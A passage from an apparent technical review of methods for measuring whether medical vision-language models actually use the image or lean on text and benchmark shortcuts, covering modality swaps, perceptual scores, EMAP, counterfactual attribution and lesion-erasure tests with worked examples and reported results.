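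Qwen2.5-3B was released about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the questions. Comparing it with the radiologists is unfair, because the model was then trained on 100,000 questions of the same kind and the radiologists were not. But the comparison does show that the wording of ReXVQA's questions and options reveals much about the answers. The held-out questions share this wording, so testing on them could not expose the shortcut.

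### Mentioning a brain scan

A prompt can also change a model's diagnosis by mentioning an image that adds no useful evidence. In *Prompts Without Evidence*, Vu and Balloccu (2026) tested how 12 open-weight models identified depression among 1,772 research volunteers in Germany and cognitive decline among 1,336 in the United States. They gave the models each volunteer's clinical record as text, after removing obvious giveaways such as mentions of suicidal thoughts.

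All the volunteers had undergone brain scans for research. Such scans reveal little about whether an individual is depressed. Earlier work on the German group tested four million statistical models, some of which combined scans with genetic and environmental data, and none was correct more than 62 per cent of the time.

In one condition, the researchers added only a statement that MRI data were available. To test which part of the statement mattered, they also tried a false claim about functional MRI, which measures brain activity, and an irrelevant passage about the weather. None of these prompts included an image. The table gives F1 scores for two small models.

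| Added to the clinical record | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, depression | Ministral-3-3B, depression | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, cognitive decline | Ministral-3-3B, cognitive decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.153 | 0.064 | 0.262 | 0.504 |
| Mention of MRI | 0.728 | 0.480 | 0.589 | 0.541 |
| False mention of functional MRI | 0.702 | 0.361 | 0.379 | 0.569 |
| Weather | 0.056 | 0.031 | 0.148 | 0.425 |

The false mention worked nearly as well as the true one for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on depression. The weather passage lowered every score, so extra text alone does not explain the gain. In further tests with other phrases, announcing that some result was available had the strongest effect, while describing a specialist's assessment had little or none. Adding pictures of the actual scan and measurements of brain regions left Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score at 0.728. Replacing the scan with an unrelated picture, such as a photograph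 of a dog, largely preserved performance across the models.

A change of threshold would explain much of the improvement in diagnosis from an empty statement. Without the statement, the two small models seldom diagnosed depression. The statement raised the probability of depression that they assigned to both patients and healthy volunteers, so more patients crossed the threshold for a diagnosis. Calling everybody depressed would give an F1 score of at most 0.57, so Qwen2.5-VL-3B must also have used the clinical record to reach 0.728. But it may have ranked patients above healthy volunteers equally well without the statement, which could be checked by comparing the AUC with and without it.

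In ordinary medical records, a scan often means that a doctor suspected something, so the existence of a scan is informative, just as a filled-in field is. The models may have learned this link from their training texts, but it does not hold for volunteers who were all scanned for research.

The larger models' scores barely changed, but they began to justify the same diagnoses with findings from the scan. Vu and Balloccu also trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to stop citing MRI. It stopped, but its scores with and without the mention were then both between 0.46 and 0.50, slightly below the 0.52 for random answers.

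### Whether the questions or the models are at fault

Some of the accuracy without images comes from sound use of the patient's history. In one Image Challenge case, the patient had recently arrived from Pakistan with skin lesions that neither itched nor felt numb. GPT-4V chose wrongly from the image alone but correctly chose leprosy from the text, partly because the disease is more common in Pakistan. A doctor would use the same fact. According to the text of another case, someone had shone ultraviolet light on a rash. Without the photograph, GPT-4V named erythrasma, a bacterial infection that glows coral red under such light. That answer is less impressive because the examiner's choice of test already suggests the diagnosis, as the biopsy field does in PAD-UFES-20.

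The rule for choosing fields in the hip and skin studies separates these cases from faults in the benchmark. A patient's origin is known before anyone interprets the image, but a list of five options exists only in a quiz, so accuracy that comes from the list will disappear in a clinic. The option list explains GPT-5's results on the 175 selected questions better than medical knowledge does, and the text-only model's success on ReXVQA has a similar source.

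However, a better benchmark would not prevent the mirages. A patient's history never justifies reporting clear lungs when there is no X-ray. The medical benchmarks in *Mirage* instructed the models to select exactly one answer, which discouraged refusals, but most of the 200 questions sent without images had no added instructions. Software can at least check that a file is attached before it passes a question to the model.

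These results do not mean that the models ignore images when they have them. Adding the image raised GPT-5's score on the 175 selected questions by 29 points. In 40 other NEJM questions, Gu, Fu and colleagues kept the text the same but replaced the image with one that matched a wrong option. GPT-5 chose the newly correct option 51.7 per cent of the time, which is well below its 83.3 per cent accuracy with the original images but far above chance.

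These results may not hold for current models, since the newest general-purpose models in *Mirage* date from late 2025. The evidence on whether newer models do better is mixed. Gemini 3 Pro relied less on the text than Gemini 2.5 Pro did in the two medical benchmarks above, but Asadi and colleagues also found that some newer versions were more likely than their predecessors to describe images they had not been given.

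## Swapping the image or the text between patients

In a swap, the model receives a complete image and a complete text, but one of them belongs to another patient. If the X-ray shows fluid around a lung and the report describes a healthy chest, the model's answer can match only one of them. Removing the image instead shows how well the model does with the text alone, but it requires choosing a filler for the missing input. A swap needs no filler because it only recombines real X-rays and reports.

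### Selective Modality Shifting

Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *On the Risk of Misleading Reports*, proposed a swap test for yes-or-no diagnoses, which they call Selective Modality Shifting. It needs no training and has four steps:

1. Give the model each patient's own image and text, and check its answer against the patient's label.
2. Keep the image, but replace the text with that of a patient who has the opposite label.
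3. Restore the text, and replace the image with that of a patient who has the opposite label.
4. Compare the accuracy in all three conditions, always scoring against the original patient's label.

They also report the negative flip rate, the share of all cases in which a swap turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

The researchers tested four general-purpose open models (LLaVA 1.5, Qwen-2 VL, Llama 3.2 and Janus-Pro) and two medical ones (LLaVA-Med and MedGemma). The models classified 10,000 chest X-rays as normal or abnormal, using images and radiology reports from MIMIC-CXR. They also checked for glaucoma in 2,000 images of the back of the eye from the FairVLMed dataset, which includes clinical notes.

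Swapping the text hurt performance far more than swapping the image. On the chest X-rays, the negative flip rate after a text swap was above 0.60 for LLaVA 1.5 and above 0.75 for Qwen-2 VL. Models often did much worse than guessing. The gap was smaller for LLaVA-Med, but medical training did not remove the problem.

Text swaps also worsened the models' calibration, which is how closely their confidence matches their accuracy. To measure it, the researchers took the probability a model gave to "yes" or "no" as its first word, sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence, and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. For example, if a model is 90 per cent confident in 100 answers and 90 are right, the gap is zero. If only 20 are right after a text swap, the gap is 70 points. After text swaps, LLaVA-Med and Llama 3.2 were wrong more often in their confident answers than in their less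 confident ones. This is largely the same finding as before, since a model that confidently repeats a clear report will be confidently wrong when the report belongs to another patient.

### A worked example

Suppose a test set has 100 patients with pneumonia and 100 without, and each ill patient has one healthy partner for the swaps.

| | Correct answers | Right → wrong | Wrong → right |
|---|---|---|---|
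| Own image and text | 160 of 200 | | |
| Partner's text | 50 of 200 | 120 | 10 |
| Partner's image | 150 of 200 | 14 | 4 |

The negative flip rate is 120/200 = 0.60 for the text swap and 14/200 = 0.07 for the image swap. Both rates come from the same experiment, so they are not independent evidence that the text matters more. If Anna and Ben exchange texts, the model receives Anna's image with Ben's text and Ben's image with Anna's text. If they exchange images instead, it receives the same two combinations. Only the scoring differs: an answer counts as correct in the text swap if it fits the image, and in the image swap if it fits the text. The numbers of correct answers in the two swaps, 50 and 150, therefore have to add up to 200.

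The same pattern appears in real results. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, repeated the test with eight models on 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal. The last column below, calculated from the text-only accuracy, shows how a model would score after a text swap if it ignored the image completely.

| Model | Own image and text | Text only | Text swapped | Image swapped | Text swapped, if the image is ignored |
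|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2 VL | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| MedGemma | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.19 |

The two swap columns add up to between 0.98 and 1.00 for every model. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored almost exactly as they would have without the image, but the image changed some of MedGemma's answers. Telling the models to prioritize the image over the report made no meaningful difference.

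The accuracies in this second study are safer to rely on than the flip rates, which it defines as a share of the originally correct answers. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.18, so at least 78 per cent of its correct answers became wrong, but the study reports a flip rate of 0.619.

### When the report deserves to win

Following the report can be reasonable, because software derived the MIMIC-CXR labels from the radiologists' reports and the text often comes close to stating the label. GPT-5 was correct in 67 per cent of cases from the image alone and 83 per cent from the text alone. If its errors on the two inputs are unrelated, then in ordinary records the text would be right and the image reading wrong in 0.83 × 0.33 = 27 per cent of cases, and the reverse would happen in 0.17 × 0.67 = 11 per cent. The text would therefore be right in 71 per cent of the disagreements. Always following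 it would produce the fewest errors in ordinary records, but this policy fails badly when researchers swap reports between patients.

Whether this reliance is a fault depends on what the model is used for. Restrepo and colleagues describe the task as assigning diagnosis codes to patient records, and a radiologist's report is a sensible source for those codes. But if a model is meant to catch errors in reports, its output must be able to contradict them.

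In *ModaLens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) measured how often the answer changed, without judging which input was right. They gave MedGemma-27B 3,199 chest X-rays with 14 questions each, then replaced each X-ray with another, nearly always from the same patient. The swap changed 4.3 per cent of answers when the model also had the report and 20.9 per cent when it did not. The rate varied widely between findings, because without the report the model answered "yes" to several questions almost regardless of the image.

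The content of the report mattered more than its length. In a smaller test with one question per X-ray, 1.4 per cent of answers changed when the full report was present and 10.3 per cent when there was no report. Deleting only the sentences about the finding being asked about raised the rate to 11.6 per cent, while replacing the report with neutral prose of the same length raised it to 8.2 per cent. Results from swapped reports may therefore exaggerate how easily a patient's answers would override an image, because "it itches" does not name a diagnosis as a radiologist's sentence does.

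### Shuffling across the whole test set

Selective Modality Shifting always picks a patient with the opposite label. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, instead replace one modality with that of a randomly chosen patient, whatever the label:

perceptual score = (accuracy with true pairs − accuracy with one modality shuffled) ÷ Z.

The divisor Z can be the model's own accuracy, which helps when comparing models on one task. It can also be 1 minus the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, which helps when comparing tasks. Gat and colleagues chose shuffling over removal partly because shuffling doesn't require a filler value.

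In the pneumonia example, about half of the shuffled texts or images would come from patients with the same label. If these swaps leave accuracy at 80 per cent, shuffling the text gives an accuracy of (80 + 25)/2 = 52.5 per cent, and shuffling the image gives (80 + 75)/2 = 77.5 per cent. Dividing each drop in accuracy by the original 80 per cent gives a score of 0.34 for the text and 0.03 for the image.

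The score for the text looks modest because half of the swaps were between patients with the same label and so created no conflict. These swaps can even raise accuracy, for example when the other patient's report is clearer, which offsets part of the loss from opposite-label swaps. Hu and colleagues therefore score the two kinds of swap separately. Here the text would score 0 for same-label swaps and 0.69 for opposite-label swaps.

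Gat and colleagues tested models that answer questions about everyday photographs and videos, not medical images. CSS was the most accurate of three models on a benchmark designed to discourage guessing from the question. On the yes-or-no questions, it was correct 83.1 per cent of the time with the right photograph and 82.5 per cent of the time with a random one.

### Comparing a model with the sum of its parts

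A model can rely heavily on both inputs without ever using one to interpret the other. To detect this, Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, developed a method called EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive function projection). It runs the model on every text with every image, then replaces each patient's score with

average score for this text over all images + average score for this image over all texts − average score over all pairs.

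The result is the closest match to the original model that can be made by adding a score for the text to a score for the image. If this version is as accurate as the original, interpreting the inputs together did not improve the original's accuracy.

Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia when its score is above zero, and pneumonia is present only when a patient has both a fever and a shadow on the X-ray.

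| Patient | Model's score | Score after EMAP |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, shadow | 5 | 2 + 2 − 0.5 = 3.5 |
| Fever, clear X-ray | −1 | 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| No fever, shadow | −1 | −1 + 2 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| No fever, clear X-ray | −1 | −1 − 1 − 0.5 = −2.5 |

The original model is right about all four patients. The additive version also diagnoses pneumonia in the two patients with only one of the signs, so its accuracy falls to 50 per cent. This drop in accuracy measures what the original model gained by combining the inputs.

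EMAP reduced a neural network's accuracy from 99.0 to 53.8 per cent on an artificial task that required combining the inputs, as it should. On questions about photographs that required both the text and the picture, accuracy fell from 70.3 to 40.5 per cent. Hessel and Lee then applied EMAP to the best models for seven tasks with social media posts, such as judging a tweet's mood from its words and picture. Accuracy hardly changed in six of the seven, even where the complex model had beaten a simple additive one. Better accuracy from a more complex model is therefore weak evidence that it combines its inputs.

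EMAP does not show which input dominates. A model that ignores the image is already additive, as is one that adds a scanner marker to a leaked biopsy field, so EMAP would not lower the score of either. The method also takes a lot of compute, because pairing every photograph in PAD-UFES-20 with every form (2,298 of each) would make 5.3 million pairs. Hessel and Lee suggest using repeated samples of about 500 cases when a dataset is too large. Even then, only 500 of the 250,000 pairs in each sample would be real cases.

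### One X-ray, two photographs

A swap can also make two images conflict. *Trick-or-Treat* (Banerjee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combined 40 real chest X-rays with synthetic photographs of outward signs of disease. Each X-ray had two photographs. In the matched pair, the photograph showed a sign of the disease that the X-ray suggested, such as crusted chickenpox blisters beside an X-ray compatible with chickenpox pneumonia. In the mismatched pair, it showed something similar but unrelated, such as ordinary acne.

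The researchers used Google's image generator to make both photographs show the same person in the same setting. They matched the person's age and sex to the X-ray records, and one to three specialist doctors approved each case. Three current models then described each photograph, once alone and once with the X-ray. The table shows how often the descriptions contained a significant error about the photograph, with arrows from the rate for the photograph alone to the rate with the X-ray.

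| Model | Matched: sign invented | Matched: sign missed | Mismatched: sign invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25% → 17.5% | 27.5% → 12.5% | 25% → 45% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.5% → 2.5% | 10% → 2.5% | 37.5% → 57.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10% → 7.5% | 7.5% → 2.5% | 35% → 45% |

All three models invented signs more often when the X-ray did not match. The increase was statistically significant for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra but not for Gemini 4 Argon, with only 40 photographs per cell. The invented signs tended to fit the X-ray. For example, GPT-6 Astra recognised pale-yellow nail polish when it saw one photograph alone, but described the same nails as discoloured, thickened and excessively curved when the photograph was paired with an X-ray showing fluid around both lungs. Those are signs of yellow nail syndrome, which can cause such fluid.

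The models may do better on matched pairs for the same reason they do worse on mismatched ones. A model that describes what it predicts from the X-ray will be right more often when that prediction is true. The models would have appeared to combine the images well if they had been tested only on matched pairs.

Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did the scoring, and the researchers did not check its judgements against doctors' judgements. The photographs may also contain subtle artefacts of the generator, which could explain some of the errors on photographs shown alone. Artefacts would not easily explain the increase in errors when the researchers added an X-ray to the same photograph.

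### Patients who could not exist

The main objection to swaps is that they can create impossible patients, such as a man's X-ray paired with a report about a pregnancy. Any shuffling of values between patients has this problem. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) illustrates it with two closely related measurements plotted against each other. The real cases lie along a diagonal line, but shuffling one measurement scatters them over the whole square plot.

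Shuffling only among similar patients reduces this problem, but according to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025), it can greatly understate an input's importance when the inputs are closely related. If every replacement report comes from a patient with nearly the same X-ray, it will be nearly the same as the original report, and the model's answer will not change however much the model relies on the reports.

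A swapped pair may also have no correct label. This is less of a problem with radiology reports, because a report describes the image and can be wrong about it, as happens when hospitals attach outdated reports to new X-rays. Symptoms, however, don't have to match the image. Patients with a fever, a cough and a clear X-ray are common, and may have bronchitis or early pneumonia. If a healthy person's X-ray is paired with a pneumonia patient's answers, the predicted risk should rise somewhat, and scoring the prediction against the label "healthy" would count a sensible response as an error.

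Trick-or-Treat avoids this by scoring only the description of the photograph. A patient can have both chickenpox pneumonia and acne, but the photograph still shows acne. The models were told that both images came from the same patient, so they could reasonably reinterpret an unclear rash somewhat, but they were also instructed to describe only what was visible. ModaLens draws the second X-ray from the same patient, which keeps sex and most of the anatomy constant. Selective Modality Shifting requires only that the two patients have opposite labels.

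Another safeguard is to let the model report a conflict. Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter (2026), in *Uncertainty, Not Concealment*, asked four open models whether a chest X-ray supported or contradicted a report, or whether the evidence was inconclusive. None of them chose "contradicts" for any of the hundreds of mismatched pairs. Qwen2-VL classed the X-ray as supporting the wrong report in at least 99 per cent of cases. Removing the "inconclusive" option barely helped the one model they tried this on, which then reported a contradiction for 3.0 per cent of normal X-rays paired with abnormal reports and 1.3 per cent of correct pairs.

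The researchers also checked whether a simple classifier could detect the conflict from the models' internal activity. It separated matched from mismatched pairs with an AUC of only about 0.65, so the models probably did not clearly represent the conflict. The study did not establish how well these fairly small models could read the X-rays at all. Offering an "uncertain" option did not remove the effect of the report in *ModaLens* either, and warning MedGemma that the report might be wrong left its answers almost as insensitive to the image as before.

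Obvious mismatches make a useful control, because a model that can read the images should detect them. *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) paired case histories with images of the wrong joint, such as a knee injury with a shoulder scan, and asked models for a diagnosis. The models often ignored the contradictory image and based their diagnosis on the history. They were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the prompt did not tell them to look for a conflict.

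None of the studies discussed here swaps real symptom questionnaires between patients, though these case histories come closest. Buckley and colleagues invented their misleading histories, and Xenochristou and colleagues used simulated patients who described their lesions wrongly.

PAD-UFES-20 would allow such a test. Researchers could swap only the answers on itching, pain, bleeding and growth between patients of the same sex and similar age with a lesion on the same part of the body. Both forms would have to be complete, or the swap would also move the blanks that mark a lesion as benign. Changing one answer at a time would show which symptom caused a shift in the prediction. Researchers could estimate how large a shift is reasonable from real patients with the same answers and a similar lesion. However, the collection has only 52 photographs of melanoma, too few to make this estimate for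 the most dangerous diagnosis.

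## Editing an input until the prediction changes

Swapping the text between patients can show that a model relies more on the text than on the image, but not which sentence it relies on, because the whole text changes at once. A counterfactual test that changes one detail can show whether the model relies on that detail, but someone has to choose the detail first.

Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, present a method that searches for revealing edits automatically, which they call Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA). It has seven steps:

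1. Record the model's diagnosis for the patient's own image and text.
2. Edit the image, the text or both until the model gives a different diagnosis.
3. Add noise to the edited image, remove it again, and repeat this several times. Accept the edit only if the new diagnosis persists every time.
4. Of the accepted edits, keep those closest to the original.
5. Give the model all four combinations of original or edited image with original or edited text.
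6. Calculate how much of the change comes from the image, from the text and from the two together.
7. Compare this split with the splits for a reference group, and flag unusual ones for a person to review.

The image editor adds noise to an X-ray and removes it in small steps, as RoentMod's editor does, but without a written instruction. The method keeps several candidate edits at once, checks what the audited model predicts for each, and drops those that leave the original diagnosis likely. The text editor deletes whole sentences or replaces them with sentences from the training texts. The method needs the model's probabilities but not its internal weights, so it also works on commercial models that return probabilities. Processing one patient takes 45 to 71 seconds on a single graphics processor.

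### Splitting the change

The method measures the change in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the original diagnosis. Writing v for the log-odds with a given pair of inputs, the three terms are

image = v(original image, edited text) − v(both edited)

text = v(edited image, original text) − v(both edited)

interaction = v(both original) − v(original image, edited text) − v(edited image, original text) + v(both edited).

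Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia from a patient's report that mentions a cough and an X-ray that contains a ward marker. The search removes both the marker and the sentence about the cough, and the diagnosis changes.

| Image | Text | Probability of pneumonia | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 95% | 3.0 |
| Original | Edited | 90% | 2.2 |
| Edited | Original | 20% | −1.4 |
| Edited | Edited | 12% | −2.0 |

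The image term is 2.2 + 2.0 = 4.2, the text term is −1.4 + 2.0 = 0.6, and the interaction is 3.0 − 2.2 + 1.4 − 2.0 = 0.2. They add up to 5.0, the whole change from −2.0 to 3.0. Their shares of that total are 84, 12 and 4 per cent. The shares use absolute values, so text that counts strongly against the diagnosis also gets a large share. The split attributes most of the change to the image, and the edit suggests that the marker is responsible.

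The same four-cell formula gives the interaction, with an edited input in place of a missing one. In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) extended this way of splitting a change in the prediction to any number of inputs. They proved that their method is the only one with a certain set of properties, one of which is that the terms always add up to the total change. With a photograph, a patient's answers and an examiner's signs, for example, one would calculate the interaction between photograph and answers both without the signs and with them. The index gives the first value a weight of two thirds and the second a weight of one third, because the signs come before both other inputs in a third of all orders.

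Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2025) introduced InterSHAP in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*. It also separates the interaction between inputs from the contribution of each input. Swift and colleagues used it on brain tumours. InterSHAP fills in a missing input, whereas CMA compares the patient with a slightly edited version of their data, which a reviewer can look at.

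### A planted hospital marker

Hasić and colleagues first tested the split on two models for which they knew which input each relied on. Each example paired a picture of a coloured digit with a text containing another number. One model had to name the number in the picture, and the other had to name the number in the text. CMA assigned 87.7 per cent of the change to the picture for the first model and 88.5 per cent to the text for the second. Both CMA and InterSHAP identified the right input for all 100 examples tested with each model.

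They then planted shortcuts. In 6 per cent of 2,182 chest X-ray studies from the public OpenI collection, they burned a hospital marker, "RVS", into the image as a cue for the label "abnormal". In a set of digits, 2 per cent of examples had a small corner marker indicating a zero, and 2 per cent had a text line beginning "Site:" that revealed the answer. They tested on examples where the model followed the planted cue even though the other evidence contradicted it.

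The table compares five methods. Detection is the AUC for separating predictions that followed a shortcut from those on examples without one. Overlap is the area shared by the planted cue and the region the method found, divided by the area that either covers, so a perfect match scores 1.

| Method | Detection, digits | Detection, X-rays | Overlap with image cue, digits | Overlap with image cue, X-rays |
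|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| InterSHAP | 0.985 | 1.000 | none given | none given |
| EAGLE | 0.808 | 0.995 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| MultiViz | 0.681 | 0.675 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| MM-SHAP | 0.438 | 0.360 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

InterSHAP detected the shortcuts as well as CMA did, so the search for edits did not improve detection. The search does show where the cue is, but a hospital that only wanted to know which predictions to check could use InterSHAP instead.

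MM-SHAP did worse than guessing. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) introduced it to measure reliance on each modality without using accuracy. If a model misreads an image and gives a wrong answer, removing the image leaves the answer wrong, so a test based on accuracy misses the image's influence. MM-SHAP hides many combinations of words and image patches, estimates how much each word or patch changes the output, and adds up the absolute values for each modality. Adding absolute values probably explains why it missed the markers. Suppose one patch with a marker contributes 2.0 and each of 40 irrelevant words contributes 0.05, half of them upwards and half downwards. The words cancel out in the prediction, but their absolute values total 2.0, so MM-SHAP reports equal reliance on image and text. For the digit model that used only the picture, it assigned 55 per cent of the contribution to the text.

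The perfect score for X-rays comes from very few cases. Hasić and colleagues started with ten X-ray studies per group and removed any in which the model had not followed the marker. Even if a method flags ten cases out of ten, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true detection rate extends down to 69 per cent.

Shortcuts in the text were harder to detect. CMA flags a prediction if its split is among the most unusual in the reference group, and the user sets the threshold. At 0.10, roughly the most unusual tenth, it flagged every prediction that followed an image marker and 73.8 per cent of those that followed the "Site:" line, with no false alarms. The 73.8 per cent is consistent with 31 of 42 analyses, or 14 examples analysed three times each. At 0.20, it flagged 81.0 per cent of the "Site:" predictions, but also 4.4 per cent of the digits and 6.7 per cent of the X-rays without a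 shortcut.

### Skin cases with short and long descriptions

Hasić and colleagues also applied CMA to a commercial model, Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, with 47 of the dermatology cases that Buckley and colleagues used. They divided the cases into three groups by the length of the description.

| Description | Cases | Image | Text | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 16 | 41.8% | 29.8% | 28.4% |
| Medium | 16 | 24.8% | 36.9% | 38.3% |
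| Long | 15 | 16.1% | 52.7% | 31.2% |

This fits Buckley and colleagues' finding that models draw on the text more as it gets longer. But the groups contain different patients and, as in their study, nobody lengthened any one case's description. A longer text also gives the search more sentences to edit. The correlation between length and the text's share was modest (0.36). Adding a patient's history to the description one sentence at a time would show whether length itself changes the text's share.

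The interaction accounted for about a third of the total, far more than in the brain tumour models, but the models, tasks and replacements for the missing input all differ.

### Shortcuts that look normal

CMA flags unusual reliance, so it can miss a shortcut that is common in the reference group. The method scores each prediction by its distance from the 25th most similar member of that group. The X-ray reference group had 100 studies, four of them with the planted marker. A prediction that followed the marker therefore had at most four close neighbours of its own kind, and the 25th was far away. If 30 of the 100 had carried the marker, the 25th neighbour could have been another marked X-ray, and the prediction would have looked ordinary.

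Real shortcuts are often that common. In PAD-UFES-20, 38 per cent of lesions have no recorded sex, and all of these appear to be benign. A reference group of 100 lesions would include about 38 of them, so a model that treated the blank as a sign of a harmless lesion would probably not be flagged. Edits could still expose the shortcut. If filling in the patient's sex changed the prediction from benign to cancer, a reviewer would have good reason to suspect that the model was relying on the form. To find common shortcuts, an auditor should inspect edits for a random sample of patients as well as for the flagged ones. Some flagged predictions will be sound, since a rare but obvious sign in the image may also produce an unusual split.

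The planted cues were also easier to find than many real ones, because each was a small mark in one place or a single line of text, and the image editor can search in small windows. A real cue such as a scanner's contrast affects the whole image, so erasing one region would leave the cue everywhere else.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models to use planted artefacts and then applied three kinds of explanation. The explanations did not reliably reveal an artefact to users who did not know what to look for, especially when the artefact was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Methods that highlight parts of the input also sometimes wrongly suggested that a model used an artefact. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports that explanations contain a significant amount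 of information about unknown artefacts. Both results can be true, because a statistical comparison of many explanations may pick up a difference that a person looking at a single explanation would miss.

An edit that changes the prediction may also describe a patient who could not exist. The text editor might remove "no fluid around the lungs" and leave a later sentence that depends on it. The check with added noise tests only whether the new diagnosis is stable, and Hasić and colleagues say it does not establish clinical validity. They also evaluate the mixed pairs without checking that the edited image fits the original text, so these pairs can still be impossible.

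The split also depends on which edit the search finds. If changing the text alone changes the diagnosis, the search may leave the image the same in all four combinations. The image term and the interaction are then zero by definition, even if some edit to the image would also have changed the diagnosis. The search may favour text edits because it uses the model's scores both to choose new sentences and to select among candidates, whereas for images it uses them only to select among candidates.

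### Erasing a lesion, and erasing something else

A model may change its answer because the edit removed a lesion or because the edit left traces. To separate the two, *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Gurram, 2026) paired every erased lesion with a harmless edit. An editing program painted over the lesion in one copy of the image and over an area of the same shape elsewhere in another copy. The model then answered the same question, such as "Is there a polyp?", about both copies.

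The main measure is

evidence sensitivity gap = share of "no" answers and referrals after erasing the lesion − the same share after the harmless edit.

The expected gap is zero for a model that ignores the image and for one that outputs "no" whenever it detects editing. The test included 219 colonoscopy, chest X-ray, breast ultrasound, and CT or MRI images that showed lesions. The table shows five of the 16 models. The last column covers the unedited images and those with the harmless edit, all of which still show the lesion.

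| Model | Erased lesions still reported | Evidence sensitivity gap | Correct when the lesion is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedScope-4B | 9.6% | 0.758 | 84.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 41.1% | 0.470 | 87.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.9% | 0.329 | 86.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.9% | 0.306 | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.5% | 0.146 | 14.4% |

Nine current general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still reported between 41.1 and 61.6 per cent of the erased lesions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported the fewest erased lesions, but it also rarely gave a correct answer when the lesion was there. Without the harmless edits, it would have looked like the best model.

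Gurram trained MedScope-4B, a small model, on images edited in this way, which partly explains its lead. The lead persisted with two editing programs that Gurram had not used in training, although the gap fell to 0.664 and 0.640. A model with a large gap can still be unsafe to use. On X-rays from another collection, MedScope-4B missed all 48 cases of air around the lung, probably because only four images in its early training showed this condition.

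A version of the model trained with erased lesions but no harmless edits learned to associate editing with the absence of a lesion. When an unfamiliar program edited another part of the image, this version reported 43.2 per cent of 125 intact lesions as absent. Adding harmless edits to its training reduced this to 16.0 per cent, or to 23.2 per cent when the training also included lesions pasted into healthy images.

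The program may not have erased the lesions completely. Gurram showed 128 images to two trainee doctors who did not know which ones the program had edited. They could hardly tell edited images from unedited ones, with AUCs of 0.54 and 0.55, but they still reported a finding in 35 of 64 readings of erased images (54.7 per cent). However, they also reported a finding in 23 of 64 readings of unedited images without lesions (36 per cent), so many of their reports were probably false alarms.

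Colonoscopy was the only type of image in which the doctors reported findings about as rarely after an erasure as in lesion-free images, and that comparison used six images of each kind. The general-purpose models detected 96 per cent of the unedited polyps and still reported 45 per cent of the 83 erased ones. This is the study's best evidence that the models often base their answers on the question instead of the image. In the other types of image, some of the "erased" lesions that the models reported may still have been visible.

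CMA could use the same safeguard. Whenever erasing a patch changes the diagnosis, the program would erase a patch of the same size elsewhere and check that the diagnosis stays the same. For a questionnaire, it could change an answer unrelated to the disease and make the same check.

### Testing the audit on models with a known answer

Nobody knows exactly what a real melanoma classifier uses, so it is hard to tell whether an audit of one is correct. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers*, therefore tried their audit on positive controls, which are classifiers they trained to detect one known sign instead of melanoma. A working audit should identify that sign.

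The audit uses an image generator with a setting for each of the seven checklist signs. Rahman and colleagues raised one setting from 0 to 1, kept the other six and the starting noise fixed, and recorded how much the classifier's log-odds changed. The settings for pigment network, blood vessels, pigmentation and regression each raised their own sign more than any other setting did, but they also altered other signs. The pigmentation setting raised the estimated blue-whitish veil by 7.2 standard deviations and pigmentation by only 3.2. RoentMod had a similar problem when its edits enlarged the heart.

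The first positive controls gave a misleading result. For the blue-whitish veil, Rahman and colleagues trained a classifier to separate the quarter of images with the highest estimated veil scores from the quarter with the lowest. But almost no images had a clear veil, with only 41 of 33,126 scoring at least 0.5. The two groups differed by 0.33 standard deviations in veil and by 1.22 in blood vessels, so blood vessels were the stronger cue for the classifier to learn. In the audit, the classifier responded much more to the dials for blood vessels and pigmentation than to the one for veil. The audit therefore failed by the rule the researchers had set beforehand, although the control itself was confounded.

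They then built matched controls by pairing each image that scored high for one sign with an image that scored low for it, was similar on the other six signs, and had the same melanoma label. The audit identified the right sign for all 16 of these classifiers, with four classifiers for each of four signs. TCAV, an established method for finding a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to a sign, identified the right sign for 11.

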